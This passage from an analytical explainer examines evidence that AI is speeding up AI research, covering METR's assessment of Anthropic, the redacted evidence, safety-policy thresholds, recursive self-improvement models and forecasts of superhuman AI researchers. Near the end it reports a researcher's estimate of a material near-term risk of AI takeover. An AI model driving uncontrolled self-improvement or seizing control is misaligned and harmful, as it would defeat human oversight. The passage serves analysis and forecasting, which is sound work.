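So far, AI has sped up Anthropic's research mainly by helping people. METR concluded that AI cannot yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs of such contributions.

METR also looked for anything likely to stop progress over the next 12 months and found no major shortage of algorithmic ideas, training compute, experimental compute or data. It has low confidence in this finding, because its picture of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. The finding also doesn't imply that a twentyfold speedup is possible, because the CES formula allows progress to continue, and even to get somewhat faster, while a shortage of experiments keeps the multiplier well below 20.

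### Did Anthropic speed up or make one big jump?

The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the same scores differently. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than Anthropic's earlier models, which can produce a one-time jump in ability. Rodriguez reports that after allowing for this jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

Anthropic's own figures from the spring fit this reading. The company drew a line through its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later but belongs to a smaller class of model, was only 1.0 point above it. At that time, a single jump could explain nearly all of the departure from the trend.

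The newer internal models continued to improve quickly after Mythos Preview, which makes a single jump harder to defend and is why METR considered a lasting change in the trend more plausible. But a jump and a lasting change could both have happened. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well. So the critics' fits still show faster progress after the jump, but by less than a factor of two.

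The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the benchmark scores were the main evidence METR could publish, not the main reason for its conclusion. METR says that the evidence it could not publish made it take the doubling more seriously.

### Did the whole field speed up?

When METR included models from all developers, the speedup was only 1.4 times. METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, making the later rise look steeper, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Naam prefers a simpler explanation, that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leaders.

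Epoch AI's analysis of public models shows an earlier acceleration. Around the middle or end of 2024, the best models began to improve about twice as fast on the ECI. OpenAI introduced reasoning models in that period, and agents were not yet good enough to have caused the acceleration.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, compares the two episodes. OpenAI's models account for the 2024 acceleration, and Anthropic's show no such change until late 2025. Each company's pace therefore doubled once, at different times, and the leading edge of the field did not speed up fourfold. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

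This objection applies more to METR's explanation than to its measurement. In Rodriguez's account of the assessment, a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. But nostalgebraist says OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, without much help from coding agents. So the fact that Anthropic's speedup lasted is weak evidence that AI caused it.

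Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This does not directly contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute, so more staff or more experimental compute could still have helped. Rodriguez, however, reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result but was convinced by it after using public data to check whether Anthropic had merely been catching up.

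### Beyond the benchmarks

Progress on well-specified tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. The index rises 29 points a year, and five points correspond to a doubling in the length of task that models complete, so that length should double about every two months. On OpenAI's real research tasks, the length that agents complete half the time doubled about every five months. These figures come from different companies, indices and success rates, so comparing them can only suggest that progress is faster on the index than on real work.

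The index can also miss progress. METR notes that models' mathematics scores have not started rising much faster, although models have begun to solve famous open problems. A test that the best models have nearly mastered cannot measure such an advance.

Revenue is a rough measure of how useful customers find the models. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Part of this acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total. Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the combined growth rate rose even without either company growing faster than before. Sales also depend on marketing and on how quickly customers adopt new tools, so they are poor evidence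 of the pace of research.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR's reasons for attributing most of the speedup to AI are also largely missing.

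Estimates of algorithmic progress would be the most useful figures for judging a twentyfold speedup, because they would measure the pace of research much more directly than the index, which combines the effects of algorithms and compute.

Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports a longer defence by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for speeding up, which would add to the risks that worry METR. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions and says AI is speeding up the company's research, though it is hard to determine by how much.

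Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions leave the public dependent on METR's judgement, as METR itself complains. Naam calls them irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress, and contrasts them with the task data that OpenAI has published.

Readers also have to take the assessment's independence partly on trust. METR disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities. Moving compute from safety to capabilities could speed up a company's model progress without any help from AI, so without the check, such a shift remains another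 possible explanation for faster progress.

### A threshold at twice the old pace

Whether the figure was above or below 2 mattered to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold requires the company to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI is responsible, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

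The threshold covers a case that Anthropic had previously neglected, in which AI speeds up research substantially long before it automates all of it. METR (2026) objected to this omission in its review of the company's February risk report.

In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa describes a private version that was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a value above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)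 agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed the threshold.

Anthropic published two more estimates before METR's assessment came out. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in September, put the speedup at 1.5 or more, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR's own figure was 1.9, which Infobae reports METR said was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The rise from 1.5 to 1.9 therefore reflects new data points as well as any real change in pace.

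In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thought the findings showed that it already had. In its next filing, on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. Rodriguez reports that the company based this on what it expected from its next models and on how fast it was already progressing. The policy allows for expectations, so the statement is consistent with the policy, but it adds no new measurement to METR's.

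### From a doubling to a multiplier

A doubling of overall progress requires more than a doubling of algorithmic progress, because training compute did not grow any faster. Assume again that algorithms and compute used to contribute equally, and that a point on the index stands for a fixed number of doublings of effective compute. If algorithmic progress is now m times as fast as before, then

2 = 0.5 + 0.5m, so m = 3

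If AI caused 80% of the gain, it accounts for 1.6 of those 2 extra units and raised the pace of algorithmic progress to about 2.6 times the old rate. The table shows the same calculation for other estimates of the overall speedup.

| Overall speedup | Where it comes from | Speedup of algorithmic progress | Part due to AI, at 80% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Low end of METR's plausible range | 1.6 | 1.5 |
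| 1.4 | Ord's reading, or all developers together | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 2 | METR's overall judgement | 3 | 2.6 |
| 3 | High end of METR's plausible range | 5 | 4.2 |

Assuming an even split matters less than the uncertainty about the speedup. If algorithms used to supply two thirds of progress, a doubling of overall progress means m is 2.5, and if they supplied one third, m is 4. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3.

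The figure of 2.6 compares Anthropic with its own past, whereas the progress multiplier compares today's Anthropic with the same company without AI help. If the other causes would have made research 1.4 times as fast without AI, the multiplier is 3/1.4, or about 2.1. But researchers already had some help from AI during the earlier period, and a company without AI would now find new ideas harder to come by than it did then, both of which raise the multiplier. A multiplier between 2 and 3 is a fair reading of METR's central estimate if METR is right about the cause. If Anthropic's speedup came mostly from reasoning training, the multiplier could be much closer to 1.

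Cotra also estimates how much faster the researchers must have become. She assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in algorithms. A two- to threefold gain in algorithms therefore requires four to nine times the labour. She raises this to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Her figure is close to the 12-fold gain Anthropic's staff reported. However, her adjustment is rough, and she says a much higher or lower figure is also plausible. Under Redwood Research's formula, which gives labour slightly more weight and leaves out the adjustment, a multiplier of 2.6 requires only about 5.7 times the labour.

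Anthropic is therefore still well short of a multiplier of 20. Even the high end of METR's range gives a multiplier of only about 5, which Kokotajlo and Lifland attach to a superhuman coder. At a multiplier of 20, overall progress would be 10.5 times as fast as it was before the speed-up, or about 160 index points a year, compared with 29 now. Anthropic would make a year's worth of its old progress in five weeks, compared with six months now. Under Redwood Research's formula, raising the multiplier from 2.6 to 20 would take about 40 times as much research labour as the company has now.

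## Would a speedup feed on itself or fade?

Anthropic would need about 40 times its present research labour to reach a multiplier of 20. It can't hire that many people, so the extra labour would have to come from better AI, which its current AI would help develop. The better AI would in turn speed up research and lead to further improvements in AI. But researchers use up the easy ideas first, so each advance makes the next one harder to find. Whether a speedup grows or fades depends on which effect is stronger.

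### When does one advance pay for the next?

In most fields, ideas get harder to find so quickly that the added difficulty cancels out the benefit of earlier discoveries. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed far more researchers to keep progressing at the same pace. AI research could differ because the systems it produces can do AI research themselves.

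Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep speeding up even if human labour and compute stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Their answer uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. If 1% more research effort makes algorithms 0.5% more efficient, the elasticity is 0.5. Acceleration sustains itself when

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

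The return to research is how much more efficient algorithms eventually become when research effort rises by 1%, given that ideas get harder to find. Research effort combines staff, agents and experimental compute. The second term is how much research effort a company gains from a more capable model, and the third is how much more capable its models become when its algorithms improve.

Multiplying the terms gives the further improvement that each improvement produces after one pass around the loop, as a multiple of the original. If the product is 0.5, a 1% improvement leads to another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, until the feedback dies out at a total of 2%. With a product of 0.95, the total would eventually reach 20%. If the product were above 1, each round would bring a larger improvement than the one before.

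The length of each round also matters, as *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out using a similar model. With a product of 1.1, the gains double after about seven rounds. Seven rounds take seven weeks if each better model starts speeding up research after one week, but three and a half years if it starts after six months.

### Where the 15% and the 9% come from

Cunningham and colleagues put numbers on the condition by measuring capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripled each year, so the return to research is ln(3)/ln(3), or 1. They set the third term to 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They derive the 6.5 from how scores rise with training compute, assuming that better algorithms help as much as more compute does.

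They have almost no evidence for the second term, so they work out how large it would have to be:

1 × (gain in research effort per point) × 6.5 > 1

The gain therefore has to be at least 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out with the coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift. Spread evenly over the 16 points, this uplift is 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). The product of the three terms is then about 0.56, so the feedback would eventually turn a 1% improvement into about 2.3% but could not keep progress accelerating.

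Even 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their uplift, and labour is only part of research effort. Under Redwood Research's formula, four times the labour gives 2.1 times the effort, or about 5% per point. But the average could hide a recent rise, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a companion note by two of the same authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and says they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

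### The input that matters most

The conclusion depends most on how fast algorithms have been improving. Published estimates range from 2.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training at the largest scale, to tenfold a year for all stages together. If the same growth in effort produced faster progress, the return to research is higher, so the threshold is lower. The table holds the growth in effort at threefold a year.

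| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Return to research | Gain in effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If algorithms improve tenfold a year, a gain of 9% per point is enough. But research effort may have grown more than threefold a year, especially since companies began to run large numbers of agents. If it also grew tenfold, the threshold would return to 15%. Anthropic's estimates of its own algorithmic progress would help, but METR's public report does not include them.

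Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the gain per point without asking staff. Older studies of the trade-off between training a better model and running it for longer imply that one extra point is worth 15% to 30% more AI labour. The effect on total research effort depends on the share of the research budget spent on running agents, which no company publishes. If a point is worth 30% more AI labour, that share would have to be just over half to reach the 15% threshold. If a point is worth 15% more, even spending the entire budget on agents would fall slightly short.

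### Do the autumn figures change the answer?

Chan, Winter and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. The 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in October may not support this, because although it is three times the figure in the original calculation, the models also improved. If Anthropic's best internal model gained points at the company's recent rate of 29 a year for five months after Opus 4.8, it would be about 28 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gain per point would then be 12^(1/28) = 1.09, the same 9% as before.

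The most recent step looks no stronger. The uplift staff reported had doubled since Claude Mythos 5, a few months earlier. Four months at 29 points a year is about ten points, so the doubling works out to 7% per point. A gain of 15% per point would require the doubling to come from fewer than five points. The polls are weak evidence, and Anthropic's index may not match Epoch AI's point for point, but the polls do not show the gain per point rising.

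METR's finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress has doubled is compatible with a product below 1, because the company's staff and compute are still growing. Cotra explains that keeping up the faster pace is harder than reaching it, because researchers who work faster also run out of easy ideas faster. If the return to research is 1 and algorithmic efficiency grows ninefold a year instead of threefold, each year brings two years' progress at the old pace, and research effort has to grow ninefold a year too. If staff and chips still supply a threefold increase, AI has to supply another threefold increase every year.

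A labour uplift that doubles every four months grows eightfold a year. Under Redwood Research's formula, that equals about three times the effort. So if the polls are right, Anthropic could keep algorithmic progress at twice its old pace. METR's central estimate implies that algorithmic progress is now at about three times its old pace, and sustaining that would take a ninefold increase in effort from AI each year.

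Zvi quotes METR, which observed no clear bottlenecks and therefore concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Cotra thinks the gains could compound extremely rapidly, but she wants much more and better evidence.

### How a growth spurt stalls

Even a product above 1 may not last. Agents will probably help with some parts of model training much more than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts. Progress speeds up while there is a lot to gain from the parts AI can improve, then stalls because the other parts hold it back. In their example, the compute costs of two necessary processes add up:

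1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is overall efficiency, A₁ is the efficiency of a process that AI cannot improve, and A₂ is the efficiency of one that it can. Suppose A₁ and A₂ both start at 2, so each process accounts for half of the cost and A is 1. Agents then double A₂ every month while A₁ stays the same.

| Month | A₂ | A | Overall gain that month | Pace, compared with tripling A in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
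| 1 | 4 | 1.33 | 33% | 3.1 times |
| 2 | 8 | 1.60 | 20% | 2.0 times |
| 3 | 16 | 1.78 | 11% | 1.2 times |
| 4 | 32 | 1.88 | 6% | 0.6 times |
| 5 | 64 | 1.94 | 3% | 0.3 times |

The agents are as productive in the fifth month as in the first, but their process now accounts for only 3% of the cost. A can never exceed 2. If their process had made up 95% of the cost at the start, A could have risen 20-fold before stalling. That is still less than three years of progress at the normal rate of tripling each year. A company could therefore progress very quickly, but only for a short time.

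Agents will probably help most with work whose results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model cheaper to run. New network designs take far more resources to test. A speedup that stalled could start again if later models could improve the parts that earlier ones could not.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) presents a simple model of agents that run out of easy gains, as agents did in METR's speedrun tests after a few thousand dollars of spending. But The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that those tests left out newer models such as Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic says wastes less effort on dead ends. One model running out of improvements is also weak evidence that a series of better models will. For the loop to continue, each model has to find enough improvements to produce a successor that can find more.

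### Faster only where answers are easy to check?

The feedback loop depends only on the abilities that help with AI research, so progress could speed up in software and mathematics alone. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could still make progress many times faster on the algorithms that improve models' coding, with much less effect on the rest of the economy.

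A narrow acceleration might broaden. Agents trying to raise benchmark scores might discover how to make models learn from far fewer examples or keep learning after release. Either discovery could help with almost any kind of work.

In Naam's comparison, agents improved more slowly on tasks from OpenAI's own research than on benchmarks. If that gap persists, benchmark scores exaggerate how much a better model helps with AI research, so the feedback is weaker than the index suggests.

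### What if AI did all the research?

People still do much of the work of AI research, which weakens the link between better AI and more research effort. In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote Chan, Winter and colleagues' paper, examined what would happen without this limit. If AI did all the research and algorithms became twice as efficient at running models, the same chips could run twice as many AI researchers. The last two terms of the condition would then multiply to 1, compared with 0.56 in the earlier calibration, so only the return to research would determine whether the condition held.

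Chan, Winter and colleagues call this return r. In their model, research labour has an elasticity of λ, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find:

r = λ/β

Acceleration sustains itself if r is above 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide, and only one lies entirely above 1.

Averaging the three areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the current rate, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, twenty times as fast after about 18, and infinitely fast after 19. Chan, Winter and colleagues acknowledge that such models break down at this extreme, since some problems have to be solved in order and chips can run only so fast. Economists have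 tested the models on industries that grow by a few per cent a year, so even the twentyfold figure is well outside the range of the evidence.

If r is below 1, the same equations imply that progress slows down, even though AI does all the research. With λ = 0.8 and β = 1, for example, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

The estimates of r could be wrong in either direction. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who published papers, which misses contributors in neighbouring fields. Most estimates also leave out improvements in post-training and treat a more capable model as equivalent to more researchers, although a brilliant researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could. These last two problems would make the true value of r higher than estimated.

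The main reason to expect a lower r is that compute grew rapidly during the years the estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from bigger experiments. If labour makes up only 0.55 of research effort, as in Redwood Research's formula, and experiments do not grow, an r of 1.4 falls to about 0.8. Whitfill and Wu's work leaves open whether more efficient algorithms would make up for this by allowing more experiments on the same chips. Full automation would strengthen the feedback considerably, but the evidence does not settle whether it would overcome diminishing returns.

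### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model treats coding and research taste separately, because they affect the loop in different ways. AI that codes faster lets researchers start experiments sooner, while AI with better taste gets more progress out of each experiment. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the process into three stages:

1. **Automating coding.** The model extends METR's time-horizon trend to a length at which, by the forecasters' guess, AI could replace a company's whole coding staff. They call this AI an automated coder. As AI takes over more of the coding, research speeds up, and better algorithms improve both coding and taste.
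2. **Automating research taste.** AI can now write all the code but still chooses experiments less well than the best people. This stage ends when its taste matches theirs, which makes it a superhuman AI researcher.
3. **Improvement without people.** AI does all the research. Faster coding helps less and less, because there is not enough compute to run all the experiments, so most further acceleration has to come from better taste.

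The forecasters call it a "taste-only singularity" when better taste alone makes each doubling of the speedup take less time than the one before. Whether this happens depends on how much more the best researchers get from an experiment than typical researchers do, how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how quickly ideas become harder to find. To estimate how quickly AI's taste improves, the forecasters looked at how fast AI had moved from weak to expert human performance at other skills.

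With their median estimates, there is no taste-only singularity, and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. But the doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. In 17%, each takes less than 0.7 times as long as the last, so they speed up at least as quickly as in their earlier model for AI 2027.

This difference has little effect on how soon research becomes twenty times as fast. Suppose the speedup is fivefold when AI takes over all the research, and the next doubling takes three months. If each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, the speedup reaches twentyfold after 6.6 months. If each takes 30% less time than the last, it reaches twentyfold after 5.1 months. Four more doublings, to 320-fold, would take almost two years in the slower case but less than four months in the faster one. Research could therefore become twenty times as fast even if the feedback were weakening, provided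 full automation had already brought a large speedup.

Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, trusts the model's forecast of when coding will be automated more than its forecast of what happens afterward. Many of the model's inputs are guesses, though METR's *Notes* describes a simpler version by Kwa that needs only eight parameters. The model dates from December 2025, before there was much direct evidence about AI's research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn's later results suggest that taste can improve quickly when experiments have a clear score.

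METR's findings have also changed the forecasters' views. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they had not expected AI to be speeding up research this much already. That is evidence of a stronger effect while people are still involved. The third stage depends mainly on how quickly AI's research taste would improve once it had passed the best human researchers, which nobody has yet measured.

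## When do forecasters expect a twentyfold speedup, and why do they disagree?

Hardly anyone forecasts a twentyfold speedup directly. Most forecasters predict when AI will reach a certain capability, and readers have to infer the speed of research from that. The closest milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, to which Kokotajlo and Lifland assigned a multiplier of 25. Superintelligence is too late a milestone, and an automated coder is too early, since they expected automated coding to bring a multiplier of only 5. If research were only five times as fast when AI took over all of it, a multiplier of 20 might come five to seven months later.

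### Three years later, then sooner again

The model behind AI 2027 predicted full coding automation in 2027 or 2028. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* moved that forecast about three to five years later. The change came more from how the forecasters modeled automation than from new evidence. They now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that Kokotajlo now predicted "around 2030" and that the group expected superintelligence in 2034. Lifland's forecast spanned decades, with a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive before 2085.

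The table gives the dates by which each forecaster thought the milestone at least as likely as not.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | During 2027 |

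The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April revision to coding agents. METR's time horizons were growing faster than the forecasters had assumed, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he reduced the length of the tasks he thought an automated coder would need to complete 80% of the time from three years to one. That second change was a judgement about what coding requires, not a measurement, and it alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate.

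Nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, so in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added another forecasting method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They extrapolated coding uplift, which is how much faster AI makes programmers. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. This excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. The forecasters hardly changed their dates but felt more confident in them.

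### Why November brought the date into 2027

Three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the forecast dates far more. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI alone makes overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, which corresponds to a multiplier of about 2.4 if algorithms and compute previously contributed equally. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4%. All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

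They used several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's work that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing uplift from each index point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

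Most of these results rely on METR's assessment, Anthropic's staff polls or its figures on automated work, so an error about Anthropic would affect nearly all of them.

The February date is the most fragile. Without changing their model, the forecasters discarded every simulation in which AI's effect had not yet reached 1.7-fold. The remaining simulations are the rare ones in which automation had gone unusually well, so they reach full automation soon. The model had given the observed 1.7-fold effect less than a 4% chance, so either the model or the observation may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the speedup in May 2026 to have been only 1.2-fold, the predicted dates moved later.

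### What faster-growing research taste would do

Jaffe and Sherburn had tried a different input in the AI Futures Model a little earlier, using TasteVal's recent three-month doubling time. The median date for superintelligence moved about 19 months earlier, from 2030.5 to 2028.9, and the chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%. They present this as illustrating what would happen if the trend continued and the results carried over to a leading company's research.

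The same assumptions give a rough date for a multiplier of 20. Claude Opus 5.5 had a compute multiplier of 2.3 in September 2026. Four more doublings would bring it to about 37 by September 2027. Under Redwood Research's formula, that is worth a factor of 37^0.45, or 5.1. The 12-fold labour uplift that Anthropic's staff reported is worth 3.9, and

5.1 × 3.9 ≈ 20

So a twentyfold speedup in autumn 2027 would need no further growth in labour, but it would need the staff polls to be right and agents to choose large, slow experiments as well as they choose small ones with a clear score. TasteVal's final scores have grown far more slowly than the compute multiplier, which is a reason to doubt that a multiplier of 37 would lead to many discoveries that people would have missed.

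### How much the bottleneck moves the date

If research taste doesn't improve, a twentyfold speedup has to come from labour, and the date depends on how well labour can replace experimental compute. The next table starts from the 12-fold uplift in October 2026 and uses three estimates of the labour needed for a twentyfold speedup: Redwood Research's formula, Ho and Whitfill's heavier weight on compute, and an elasticity of substitution of 0.83 with equal weights.

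| Labour needed | Date if uplift doubles every 4 months | Date if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 230 times | Early 2028 | Summer 2029 |
| 8,000 times | Late 2029 | Early 2033 |
| 108,000 times | Early 2031 | Mid-2035 |

The staff polls suggest a doubling time of roughly four months. If staff exaggerated and the true uplift in October was only 2.5, each date in the middle column would be about nine months later. Uncertainty about the bottleneck moves the date by three years, so two forecasters could agree about how useful agents are today and still predict dates that are years apart.

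### What METR's forecasters expected in 2025

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a small pilot survey on a much lower threshold. They asked eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters", who had done exceptionally well at predicting events of all kinds. Participants estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would mean progress at three times the old pace, whatever the cause. The median was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

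Three times the overall pace corresponds to a multiplier of 5 if the whole gain comes from algorithms. Both groups would presumably have given a much smaller chance to a twentyfold speedup by 2029.

They also said how new evidence would change their forecasts. If AI did better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the medians would be 20.5% and 18%. The superforecasters' estimate would more than double, nearly matching the experts'. Scores above the human level on RE-Bench would hardly change the forecasts, because many forecasters already expected them by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the AI experts would consider the threefold pace more likely than not, but some superforecasters would remain much more sceptical.

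METR's later measurement does not settle the question. METR found that Anthropic's pace had doubled, rather than tripled, compared with 2024 and 2025. For the field as a whole, Epoch AI found an earlier doubling in 2024, and METR found a further speedup of 1.4 times. Together these give 2.8 times the pace before 2024, which is probably too high because METR's baseline includes part of the 2024 acceleration. The new pace would also have to last. The latest period that counts is 2027 and 2028, so if progress in 2027 were twice the old pace, progress in 2028 would have to be four times the old pace to average a tripling. Still, progress is much closer to the threshold than one would expect from an 8% chance.

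### OpenAI's two measures

Both groups in the pilot thought post-training was the part of AI development most likely to accelerate, but at OpenAI the most striking acceleration has been in pretraining, where a model learns to predict text. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyse the company's figures for log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, on code the models had not seen. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

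OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could begin as soon as 2027, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He reasons by analogy with mathematics, where a model suddenly began to answer long-standing questions at a log-perplexity of about 0.76. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take over three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

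A sevenfold change in this measure is not a sevenfold speedup of research, because larger training runs also lower log-perplexity. OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its pace on a measure similar to METR's main one for Anthropic. Both results could be right if better prediction takes time to show up in finished models, or if benchmarks miss part of the improvement. But forecasters will expect very different progress by 2027 depending on which measure they trust.

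### Forecasters whom 2026 surprised

Several people who took automated AI research seriously had expected it to arrive more slowly. In August, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably take a breakthrough that broke the existing trends. He had thought progress in 2025 might be unusually fast, but it had been only somewhat faster than before. According to Zvi, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. The lowest speedup METR considers plausible for Anthropic is 1.3.

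Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives one reason for such errors. Its author had expected agents' time horizon to be about four times as long on easy-to-check programming tasks as on METR's tasks, but it turned out to be about 20 times as long. He had also expected progress in 2026 to be slightly slower than in 2025, but came to expect it to be considerably faster.

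The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the pace of research would double in early 2028, when agents might have a time horizon of six months. METR reported that the pace had already doubled at Anthropic when the time horizon was about a week. Either agents help research much earlier than the post assumed, or something other than agents caused much of the speedup at Anthropic.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, once argued that AI would take off slowly. In November 2026, speaking for himself, he saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months", according to the newsletter *AI #194*. That forecast is about takeover, not how much AI will speed up research, and a risk can be worth taking seriously even if its probability is far below one half. Mother Jones notes that even among people who worry about AI takeover, most think such extreme risks are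 more likely to be years away.

### Why others expect less

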